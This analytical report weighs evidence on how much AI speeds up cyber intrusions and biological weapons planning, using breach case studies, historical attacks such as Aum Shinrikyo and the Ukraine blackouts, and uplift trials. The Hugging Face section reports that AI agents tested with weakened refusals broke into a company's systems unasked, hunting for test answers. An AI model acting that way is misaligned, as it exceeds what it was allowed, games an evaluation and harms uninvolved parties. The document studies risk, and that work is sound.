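| Sygnia | 72 hours | "Weeks", by Sygnia | One person, with AI running four kinds of task at once |
| Microsoft | About 7 minutes to subscriber records; three more servers within 13 | None | Unknown |
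| Anthropic | About 34 hours to take login data from over 40 organisations | None | AI agents did nearly all of it |
| Anthropic | About 3 hours from one stolen credential to full control of a cloud system | None | People typically chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data |

Only Unit 42 and Sygnia compare their cases with human work, and both comparisons are the investigators' own estimates. Nobody had a human team repeat either attack. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, gave a slightly different figure of "at least 10 days" in CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*. This may be the same estimate, since two working weeks are ten days.

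The size of the speed-up depends on whether the two weeks are calendar time or working time. An attack that takes ten hours is about 34 times faster than one that takes two calendar weeks (336 hours), but only eight times faster than one that takes ten eight-hour working days (80 hours). Much of the apparent gain may come from software working through the night. The saving in labour could be larger than either figure suggests, because Unit 42 compares the damage with that of a coordinated effort by several red teams, groups of specialists who attack an organisation to test it.

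The 72 hours in Sygnia's case is longer than the two-day median time to data theft in Palo Alto Networks' cases. But the median covers only the time to the first confirmed theft, while the attacker in Sygnia's case also searched for credentials, set up lasting access and disrupted services to pressure the victim, all at the same time. Unit 42 counted more than 50 MITRE ATT&CK techniques in its case, and the attacker's agents left behind an 80-page report on the company's weaknesses. AI seems to have helped both attackers do more within the same few days, rather than reach the first theft unusually quickly.

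Microsoft's seven-minute case is also less unusual than it sounds, because CrowdStrike had already recorded an intruder who began stealing data within four minutes of entry. Microsoft timed the attack from the first command that investigators recovered, so the seven minutes exclude any earlier preparation. Microsoft linked the operation to an attacker's copy of an AI tool for security testing, but could not show how the operator and the AI divided the work. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) adds that Microsoft found the same habits in seven other intrusions, including at a government body and a national rail operator.

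Microsoft's better evidence of AI's contribution is that the operation changed its approach and tried again when something failed, sometimes within minutes, and ran several tasks side by side. An experienced human intruder would also adapt this way, but probably not on several tasks at once.

None of these networks was well defended throughout. Sygnia found that gaps in the victim's monitoring and preparation had helped the attacker. In Unit 42's case, the company's ordinary controls blocked an attempt to plant hidden access, but the attacker needed no previously unknown flaw for the rest of the attack. Like the yearly figures, these cases leave out attempts that failed early.

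### How much the attackers automated

Victims' logs record what an intruder did, but often not whether a person or an AI decided to do it. Anthropic can see more of these decisions because the attackers were giving instructions to its models. In most of its network cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and looked through what the AI had stolen. These cases, like the biology ones, are notable rather than typical.

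One group of criminals attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days by repeating a method that had already worked once. *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin* (Saxton, 2026) reports that a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got into at least 14. Figures for how often AI-assisted attackers succeed are rare, and this one comes from an unusually successful campaign. Another group, including two undergraduates, targeted around fifty organisations, and some of its automated research continued while its members were away.

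Anthropic says that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but this is the company's judgement, with no comparison group to support it. The people involved weren't novices. One of the undergraduates had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, and the activist had built custom tools. The cases are better evidence that AI lets one capable person do a team's work than that it lets anyone become a capable intruder. For an attacker who would otherwise have to recruit that team, this removes much of the difficulty of coordinating people and the risk of discovery that comes with it.

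AI also helps with the later stages of an attack, where people who make the friction argument in biology assume it adds little. When Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, it found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

AI might also reduce how much discovery delays an attacker. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report used agents to check whether security products had started to recognise its tools, and to rebuild those that had been detected. Defenders used to gain some time whenever they learned to recognise a tool, because the attacker had to stop and replace it. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, at least in theory, replace their tools faster than defenders can respond. Saxton, who has worked in government security, writes that putting a new detection rule into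 use in government typically takes weeks, mostly because people are waiting for one another's approval. Government defenders could therefore recover some of the lost time by approving rules faster, without new technology.

The attackers in these network cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Mythos-class models. So the intrusions don't show what an attacker could do with a model like the ones in AISI's latest tests.

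### The accident at Hugging Face

The most detailed public record of an AI agent carrying out an intrusion comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safety refusals reduced. The models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. No one had told them to attack the company, so this was not misuse.

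Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) reconstructs 17,613 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the duration at four and a half days, or an average of one action every 22 seconds. The busiest day, a Saturday, had 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that most of the actions failed.

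Thousands of failures might have wasted months of a human team's work. The agent could keep trying because each failure took only seconds and didn't end the attempt. Even an approach with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent tries. Real tries aren't independent, but they come closer when an agent switches to a different approach after a failure than when it repeats the same mistake. Hugging Face similarly concluded that such agents let an attacker test many more paths and replace failed ones much faster.

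Retries do not help if every available route is closed. The criminals who attacked thirty AI companies also tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

Those failed actions left traces that should have helped the defenders, but traces are a risk to the attacker only if somebody is ready to act on them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion earlier that week, after the agent had been moving through its systems over a weekend. The company then used AI tools to analyse the records in hours instead of days. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

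Two features of the accident limit what it shows about deliberate attacks. OpenAI supplied the computing power and used models including an internal prototype more capable than its public ones, and few attackers would have either. The agent also wasn't trying to cause damage. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical report said the agent issued destructive commands to the company's cloud systems only in a mode that simulates the result. Hugging Face found that the agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials but had not tampered with the company's public models. It is unknown how much damage the same agent could have done in four and a half days if told to.

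### Faster and cheaper, with familiar methods

*When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet threats, is one of the more careful sceptical responses to the accident. It points out that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, that the methods were mundane, and that AI companies benefit when their products look dangerously powerful. It also notes that the strongest models were solving only about 10–20% of the tasks in demanding tests of exploitation. On this view, AI changes the speed, scale and cost of attacks but not what an attacker fundamentally has to do.

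Suspecting that the story was marketing was reasonable when OpenAI's account was the main source. That suspicion became harder to sustain after Hugging Face, the victim, published its own records, because it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how far an intruder had got. The 10–20% figure matters less after AISI's December results, though the tests differ and a model that takes over a whole simulated network could still be poor at some kinds of exploitation. The point about safeguards is sound for customers of the leading companies, but safeguards offer less protection against people who use open models.

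Other sceptics, according to the research group Epoch AI, point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its release. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected one within weeks, but it is weaker evidence about a period of two years, during which models will improve and more people will get access to them. The absence of a catastrophe also doesn't show whether attackers tried and failed, safeguards stopped them, or capable people never wanted to cause one.

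The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber agency, agrees with the sceptics that the methods are old but draws a more worrying conclusion. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, says there may be an "unprecedented rise" in incidents because attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). When he said this on 3 November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws researchers were finding.

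Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and reducing their costs, largely because they could combine ready-made attack software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Microsoft's annual security report similarly says that AI has cut the work after entry from "days to minutes" without introducing new methods of attack (summarised in Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*).

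Ordinary security precautions should still work against AI attacks that use familiar methods. But many neglected systems may have escaped attack only because skilled intruders had limited time and spent it on more valuable targets. If AI makes it possible to carry out the same attacks in an afternoon for a few dollars, those systems lose that protection.

The NCSC changed its language after AISI's latest test. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". This is consistent with its statement a week earlier, in November, which described what criminals were doing with the tools they had, because the December statement responded to a test of stronger models with their safeguards off. If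 open models catch up as quickly as they have before, the November description could be out of date within a year.

### Speed and severity

Copying a customer database in seven minutes instead of two days does not change what is stolen. None of the intrusions above caused mass casualties or damage across a whole society, and the worst outcomes were large thefts and extortion. In Anthropic's cases, for example, criminals reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records and took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. One group claimed it could control the current in an energy company's home electric-car chargers, which was the nearest thing to a physical effect, but Anthropic reports this only as the group's claim.

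Speed can still make an attack more severe, because an intruder who finishes before anyone responds can do damage that a slower one would not have time for. Speed also lets a small group reach many organisations before the first victims warn the others. The group can reach even more by breaking into one supplier, as when criminals in Anthropic's report used a software company to reach the data of about 200 of its customers. Society-wide damage might come from many moderate attacks at once, even if none of them is unusually sophisticated.

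But stealing data from 200 companies is very different from keeping hospitals or power stations out of action for weeks. To do that, an attacker would have to disrupt systems while their operators were trying to restore them, possibly with backups and manual controls, and none of the published times covers that work. Ransomware criminals also usually want a victim that can recover and pay. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI will very probably make hostile groups faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. If so, most of the extra capacity will go into theft and extortion, and the risk of catastrophe will depend on the much smaller number of groups that want lasting damage.

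Some of those groups may be states. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That forecast covers a wide range of severity, since an attack on a power company could mean anything from a stolen mailbox to a regional blackout. AISI's industrial range is the closest of these tests to the blackout case, but the published result predates the GPT-6 models and involved no defenders. Testing a current model against an industrial network, with staff watching for alarms and working to keep the plant running, would provide much better evidence about severity than another speed record.

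## How long past attempts at mass harm took

The usual breach figures stop before any physical effect, such as when an intruder controls a power company's computers but has not yet cut anyone's electricity. Records of attacks aimed at physical or mass harm continue past that point. Such records are very rare, though, and the times they give include long periods when the attackers were waiting, hiding or doing something else.

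### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, one of the five programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared, tried to cause mass casualties between 1990 and 1995. Few violent groups have had such resources. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) that the cult had 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide and more than $1 billion in assets. The cult also recruited scientists and engineers.

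The best account of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme comes from interviews that a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, conducted with cult members, some of them on death row. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises the interviews. Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader, ordered a biological weapon early in 1990, after a humiliating election defeat. Within months, members had released their product near six sites. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice.

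That autumn, police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult took the arrests to mean a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It resumed work on the weapons in 1992, apparently on a whim of Asahara's. Further biological attacks in 1993 also harmed nobody. Neighbours complained about the smell from one release, and police took samples, but no one tested them until after the subway attack in 1995.

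The cult's chemical programme did kill people. According to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, an attack in Matsumoto in June 1994 killed 8 people and injured 140, and the attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 and injured more than 5,800. Other counts differ slightly. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) lists ten chemical attacks by the cult, so most caused few or no casualties.

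The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* (2018) dates the group's serious chemical work to 1993, at most about 18 months before the Matsumoto attack. The programme employed about 80 people, and estimates of its cost run as high as $30 million. The chemical work fits well within two years, but Asahara had founded the group in the mid-1980s and spent years gathering the money, recruits and loyalty that the programme needed, so someone starting without an organisation would need much longer.

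The police gave the cult a lot of time. About four months after Matsumoto, chemical evidence from outside one of the cult's buildings and records of its purchases strongly implicated it, but the police did not confront it. The National Academies attribute that decision largely to a law that protected registered religious groups. GSN's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary of the Danzig team's findings, says that law enforcement was "remarkably lax" but that its occasional actions made the cult shelve its programmes several times. Fear of discovery delayed the cult by at least a year, although nobody had discovered anything.

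Fear of discovery can also hurry an attacker. By March 1995, the police had learned of the cult's chemical weapons and were preparing raids, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. The cult found out and attacked the subway before the raids began.

Aum Shinrikyo was poorly managed throughout. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership for holding back its engineering. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Danzig also pointed out that the head of the biological programme had trained in a different branch of microbiology and lacked hands-on experience of the work, which fits the theory that tacit knowledge is a barrier. Bleek thinks the biological programme had so many problems that solving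 any one would have left others in the way.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes that mass-casualty bioterrorism is probably much harder than people often claim. The Strategist, by contrast, argues that Aum Shinrikyo could have killed tens of thousands with a little more time or luck. I find Rosenau's reading more convincing for the biological programme, which had years, money and several attempts but injured nobody. The Strategist's reading is more plausible for the chemical programme, which had at least produced a working weapon, but I doubt that a little more luck would have raised the death toll a thousandfold.

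### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes containing anthrax to US senators and news organisations. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) records 22 infections and five deaths. About 10,000 more people took antibiotics as a precaution.

The investigation concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) takes no position on his guilt.

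Investigators thought the work could have happened during two periods of about a week, one before each mailing, and focused on people who had access to the laboratory then. If they were right, the attacker prepared each batch in days, but nobody measured how long the work took. According to Arab News, experts told the council's panel that preparation could have taken from two days to several months, and the panel could not establish how much skill the attacker needed.

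Both estimates are well under two years, but an outsider would have had to start much earlier. According to the Department, Ivins had created and maintained the source material himself as part of his job. He already had the training, equipment and access that an outsider would have needed years to acquire, if they could acquire them at all. The case therefore supports the view that friction is a weak limit on skilled insiders, but it doesn't show how quickly a novice could do the same.

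The low death toll may not show the limit of what the attacker could do. In the September letters, the attacker told readers to take penicillin, which suggests the aim was not to kill as many people as possible. The Department proposed that Ivins acted because he feared his life's work would fail without some unexpected event, and a frightening attack could have saved it without killing many people.

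The damage lasted far longer than the preparation. The Postal Service closed two mail-sorting centres, reopening one after 26 months and the other after almost 41. The investigation took seven years and more than 600,000 working hours. A definition of catastrophe based only on deaths would exclude nearly all of these effects.

### Attacks on physical infrastructure

Stuxnet was a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists and former officials have attributed it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has formally acknowledged it. Security researchers traced the earliest work to about 2005. The best-documented damage came in late 2009 and early 2010, when Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service. Iran replaced them within months, and estimates of how long the attack delayed its nuclear programme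 range from almost no time to about two years.

So two of the world's most capable governments took about four years to cause damage that the victim repaired in months. But they were trying to slow the plant down without anyone realising it was under attack, which probably made the project longer and the damage smaller. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed would face a different and perhaps easier problem.

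On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, after at least six months inside the companies' networks. Staff restored the electricity within about six hours by travelling to the substations and operating the equipment by hand. In December 2016, a second attack cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity consumption for a little over an hour, again after roughly six months of access. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

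A two-year period could fit several six-month attempts. Quick recovery limited the harm, and no model has yet had to overcome that in AISI's industrial range. The security company Dragos later argued that the 2016 attackers had wanted to cause longer-lasting damage and had failed. If so, a state agency with another year of experience, attacking a country it had attacked before, still couldn't keep the power off for two hours. This may not apply elsewhere, since a grid whose staff could no longer run it by hand might take much longer to recover.

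Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US infrastructure networks, including those of energy, water and transport organisations. In February 2024, US agencies said the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis or war, but they reported no disruption up to then. China denies involvement.

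Those five years of access don't show how difficult it was to cause damage. The group may have been able to cause some in the first month and preferred to wait, or it may never have been able to cause much.

### How much of the time was work

| Case | Elapsed time | Resources | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, biological | 1990 to at least 1993, with a long pause | Wealthy cult with some trained scientists | No known casualties |
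| Aum Shinrikyo, chemical | Up to 18 months from serious work to first mass attack; nine more to the second | About 80 people; up to $30 million | 21 dead and over 5,900 injured in two attacks |
| Anthrax letters | Days to months of preparation; three weeks between mailings | One laboratory insider, according to investigators | 5 dead, 17 others ill; mail centres closed for years |
| Stuxnet | About four years | Two governments, according to press reports | About 1,000 centrifuges lost, replaced within months |
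| Ukraine, 2015 | At least six months from entry | State intelligence service | 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | About six months from entry | State intelligence service | A fifth of Kyiv's consumption, for about an hour |
| Volt Typhoon | At least five years of access | State-sponsored group | No disruption reported |

No one recorded how much of each period was spent working, so that share is mostly guesswork. Aum's case allows a rough estimate. The group abandoned its weapons work in autumn 1990 and resumed at some point in 1992, a gap of between one and a little over two years. That is between a fifth and almost half of the five years from its first biological attack to its subway attack. The remaining time included work, but also failed projects and changes of plan on Asahara's orders.

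The attacker who sent the letters must have done nearly all of their waiting in the three weeks between the mailings. In Ukraine, the intruders needed some of their six months to learn how the companies operated, but both attacks came shortly before Christmas, and the intruders may have chosen that timing. Stuxnet took years of technical work, intelligence gathering and political decisions, and the public record doesn't show how long each took. Volt Typhoon spent most of its time waiting, if the US agencies are right about its purpose.

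AI can shorten the work but has much less effect on the other causes of delay. A faster Volt Typhoon would still have waited for a crisis. Advice from a model would not have prevented the arrests that frightened Aum's leaders, and it probably would not have made Asahara less capricious. Dividing five years by a model's speed-up on individual tasks would therefore give a badly misleading estimate of how long a similar group would take today.

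The cases also show that attackers can try again after an attack is discovered, until somebody identifies them and acts. Doctors diagnosed the first anthrax victim at the start of October 2001, and the attacker mailed the second batch of letters within a week. Japanese police scientists identified the poison used in Matsumoto six days after the attack, but the cult was still free to attack again nearly nine months later.

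The Matsumoto attack, the anthrax letters and the two Ukrainian blackouts each took two years or less, so the time needed would not by itself rule out similar attacks in the near term. But the deadliest of the four killed eight people and the longer blackout lasted about six hours, far below most thresholds for catastrophe, so it would be a mistake to treat their timings as estimates of how long a catastrophe takes.

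### What so few cases can support

*The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo* points out that people could draw very different conclusions from the subway attack. Some might see a broken taboo and technical problems that the next group might overcome, while others might see a group that had a billion dollars and its own scientists but still failed to kill on the scale it wanted. More cases would help settle which view is right, but there are hardly any.

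Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and release an airborne biological weapon, those of Aum and the anthrax mailer. The mailer's letters killed people, but Aum's biological attacks did not. Taken as a sample, one success in two attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

There may have been more than two cases. Nobody noticed Aum's 1990 biological attacks at the time, and they became known largely because the cult later committed a much more visible crime. Another group could have failed unnoticed and then given up. If such failures exist, the known cases make success look more common than it is.

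Plots that the police stopped early are missing too. This probably removes slow attempts more often than fast ones, as with the network breaches that security firms investigate, so the remaining cases may be faster than typical. Some groups presumably never got past talking, and it's unclear whether those count as attempts.

The attackers also had different aims, and only Aum clearly wanted to kill huge numbers of people. The blackouts may have been meant to intimidate, Stuxnet to delay a nuclear programme and Volt Typhoon to gain an advantage in a war that hasn't happened. A small effect is good evidence of friction only if the attacker was trying for a large one. That leaves Aum, a very unusual group, as the only well-funded one in the sample that tried to cause mass death and fell short.

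All of these efforts also began before AI could give much help, so they are a useful baseline for what attackers could do with books, colleagues and ordinary software. Other conditions have changed since then too. The US Senate staff quoted an American official who said of Aum that "they weren't on our radar screen". A billion-dollar apocalyptic cult that bought military equipment would probably attract more attention now, though a small group working with a model might attract less.

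### The FBI's warning of December 2026

AI-enabled attackers are now trying to get into the same kinds of organisations. In the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, the bureau says that campaigns since at least October have targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. A presidential order requires the term, and the bureau isn't claiming that the attackers have a superhuman system.)

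The FBI describes attackers using AI from reconnaissance through to data theft, but reports no physical harm. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), the FBI named no affected US agencies and announced no arrests. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some on infrastructure organisations. Officials attributed most of the technology outages in the preceding weeks to technical faults, although the Agriculture Department reported a security incident.

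An attack on "critical infrastructure" can be a theft of records, and the activity that the FBI describes in its warning looks more like the thefts in Anthropic's and Microsoft's cases than like the Ukrainian blackouts.

But the lack of reported damage is only mildly reassuring, because the campaigns had been under way for about two months when the FBI published its notice, and the intruders in Ukraine spent at least six months inside the networks before they turned anything off.

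## How far AI shortens biological work

In biology, unlike in a computer network, a person still has to do much of the work by hand, so researchers have tested AI's effect on both planning and laboratory work. In planning trials, people answer questions or write a plan, and their work is graded by experts or against an answer key. In bench trials, people carry out harmless laboratory tasks, and assessors check whether they succeeded. Models from the same few months of 2025 helped novices a lot in one planning trial but much less, if at all, in the only large bench trial.

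### Novices planning on paper

Peppin and colleagues reviewed 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI, neither of which found significant uplift from AI. In RAND's study, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.64 for the difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time.

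In OpenAI's study, participants with access to GPT-4 tended to score higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, by 0.88 points among biologists and 0.25 among students. Both this study and RAND's are now mostly of historical interest. RAND used models from the summer of 2023, in public versions that often refused to help, whereas OpenAI gave its participants a version with fewer restrictions.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger planning trial. They collected plans from 527 people across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including 139 in biology. The biology participants had passed at least one relevant university course but had no degree in the subject. Some planned with the internet, some with an unreleased AI model, and some planned with the internet first and then revised their plan with the model. The biology scenarios called for at least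 100 casualties. The experts who graded the plans did not know which ones involved AI.

An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for new plans and for revised ones. Nothing in biology met that standard, but another of the four weapon categories did, so the method can detect an effect. Gupta and colleagues report that later changes to the model removed that effect. The standard is strict enough to miss a modest gain, and the result covers only one model.

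The experts rated the model's teaching as expert-level in 19% of the biology cases. Even so, the more sceptical of the two expert panels gave the AI-assisted plans an average 2.6% chance of reaching the casualty goal. Nobody carried out a plan, so that figure is a judgement, but it suggests that a novice can receive good instruction and still write a poor plan.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tests, all done at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task each. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could compare answers from several models,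 including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times. This is a large gain, though most of their answers were wrong even with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times as accurate with AI, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without AI.

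On the virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1% and experts 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these scores probably overstate how well the novices did relative to them. Surprisingly, the models often did better alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, a model by itself scored 49.2% and novices using AI scored 25.3%. The novices' answers therefore missed some of what the models could do, even on tests that involved no laboratory work.

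AI did not help on one of the eight tests, a long design exercise that is perhaps the closest of them to planning a real project. Novices without AI scored 58.2% and novices with it 53.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because they gave everyone the key published paper, so nobody had to search for it. If so, AI may add much less for a novice who already has the right document. (They also left part of the instructions out by mistake, and some models refused the task, which makes this result less reliable than the others.)

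Averages can hide a few people who gain a great deal. Reflection AI, which publishes its models' weights, describes a trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a laboratory plan. Ten used the company's Beam model, and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's total points.

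Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift, although the zeros do show that most participants made no progress in five hours. The person who scored 56, however, might have done well with a search engine too, or might be the one novice in ten who knows how to get useful work out of a model. A single attacker with that skill would matter more than the group's average.

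### Trained biologists planning on paper

In 2025 Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's trials with novices that year contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also note that earlier trials had as few as eight to ten participants. In one of Anthropic's novice trials, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

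Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes two more trials. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card, participants using Mythos Preview wrote virology plans with an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Because Opus 4.5 did better than the newer Opus 4.6, a difference of one failure may mean little.

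Those figures compare one model with another, so they do not measure uplift. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial wiki page, puts the average for people with only the internet at 11.6 critical failures. If that is right, people using the best model had over 60% fewer critical failures, which would be a large effect for people who were already skilled.

But one critical failure is enough to ruin a plan, and no participant produced a complete one. Participants in the second trial wrote plans for a biological catastrophe, and graders judged none of the plans both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

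It is hard to tell how far a plan with 4.3 failures is from working. A trained biologist might find and correct the remaining mistakes in the first few weeks of laboratory work, in which case the plan was nearly good enough. Or the mistakes might be ones that people recognise only after years in a particular field. The wiki page suggests some of both. According to it, specialists who tested Mythos Preview on a harder problem, the design of new weapons, criticised it for making plans too complicated and for failing to separate feasible ideas from infeasible ones. Jia and colleagues think that kind of judgement takes years to acquire.

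### Novices at the bench

Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial of AI assistance so far, in which 77 novices had AI and the internet and 76 had the internet alone. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in mid-2025. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for work of concern to biosecurity specialists. Participants received goals without instructions, had to work out which supplies they needed, and could repeat a task as often as they liked. Those with AI used leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the biology safety filters switched off.

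| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the task where AI seemed to help most | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed that task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The risk ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI making novices about a quarter as likely to finish, or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

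A statistical model fitted after the trial had ended combined all five tasks. It estimated a risk ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. For the whole core sequence, it estimated a risk ratio of 1.3, again with an interval that includes the possibility of no effect.

The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence about a modest one. The result still surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had tried to predict it, according to a post by one of the trial's authors (METR, 2026).

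People with AI succeeded at one task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The average treats anyone who never succeeded as having taken the full eight weeks, so the six days reflect a higher success rate as well as faster work. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in time on the other tasks or on the core sequence. Saving six days out of eight weeks is small compared with the saving Unit 42 estimated for its network case.

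Specialists had expected the task that went faster to be hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor and judge their progress partly by eye. More than half of the internet-only group completed it without a mentor or an AI model. This supports the view of Jia and colleagues that novices can learn some hands-on skills in weeks, although few of the same people completed the rest of the sequence.

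### How progress can rise when completion does not

Hong and colleagues monitored 22 steps, and at 21 of them more people got through in the group with AI. People who doubt that friction limits misuse could cite this as evidence that AI helps almost everywhere. Those who think friction does limit misuse could cite the results for the core sequence as evidence that AI makes no difference to the outcome. The two results are compatible, and both come from the same participants.

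To complete the core sequence, a participant had to succeed at three tasks, so the chance of finishing is the three success rates multiplied together. If those rates were 50%, 40% and 30%, only 6% of people would finish. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few finishers, one or two people can change the result. Even if AI made novices 1.42 times as likely to finish, raising the rate from 6.6% to 9.3%, a group of 77 novices with AI would produce four or fewer finishers about one time in seven.

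A difficult late step also makes earlier gains harder to detect. For example, if 40 people without AI reach the last step of a project and one in eight passes it, five finish. If AI brings 55 people to that step without making it easier, about seven finish. Fifteen more people reached the last step, but only about two more finished, too few for a trial of this size to distinguish from luck. The extra fifteen might also do worse than one in eight, since they needed help to get that far.

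A longer trial might have found more uplift, but only if the participants who got further could eventually have learned the last step. Each participant could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory, and an attacker with two years would have far more, so why participants failed matters more than how often they failed.

### How much of the failure came from bad advice

An obvious explanation for the low completion rate is that the models gave good advice but novices lacked the hands-on skill to follow it. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation for one of the three core tasks. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

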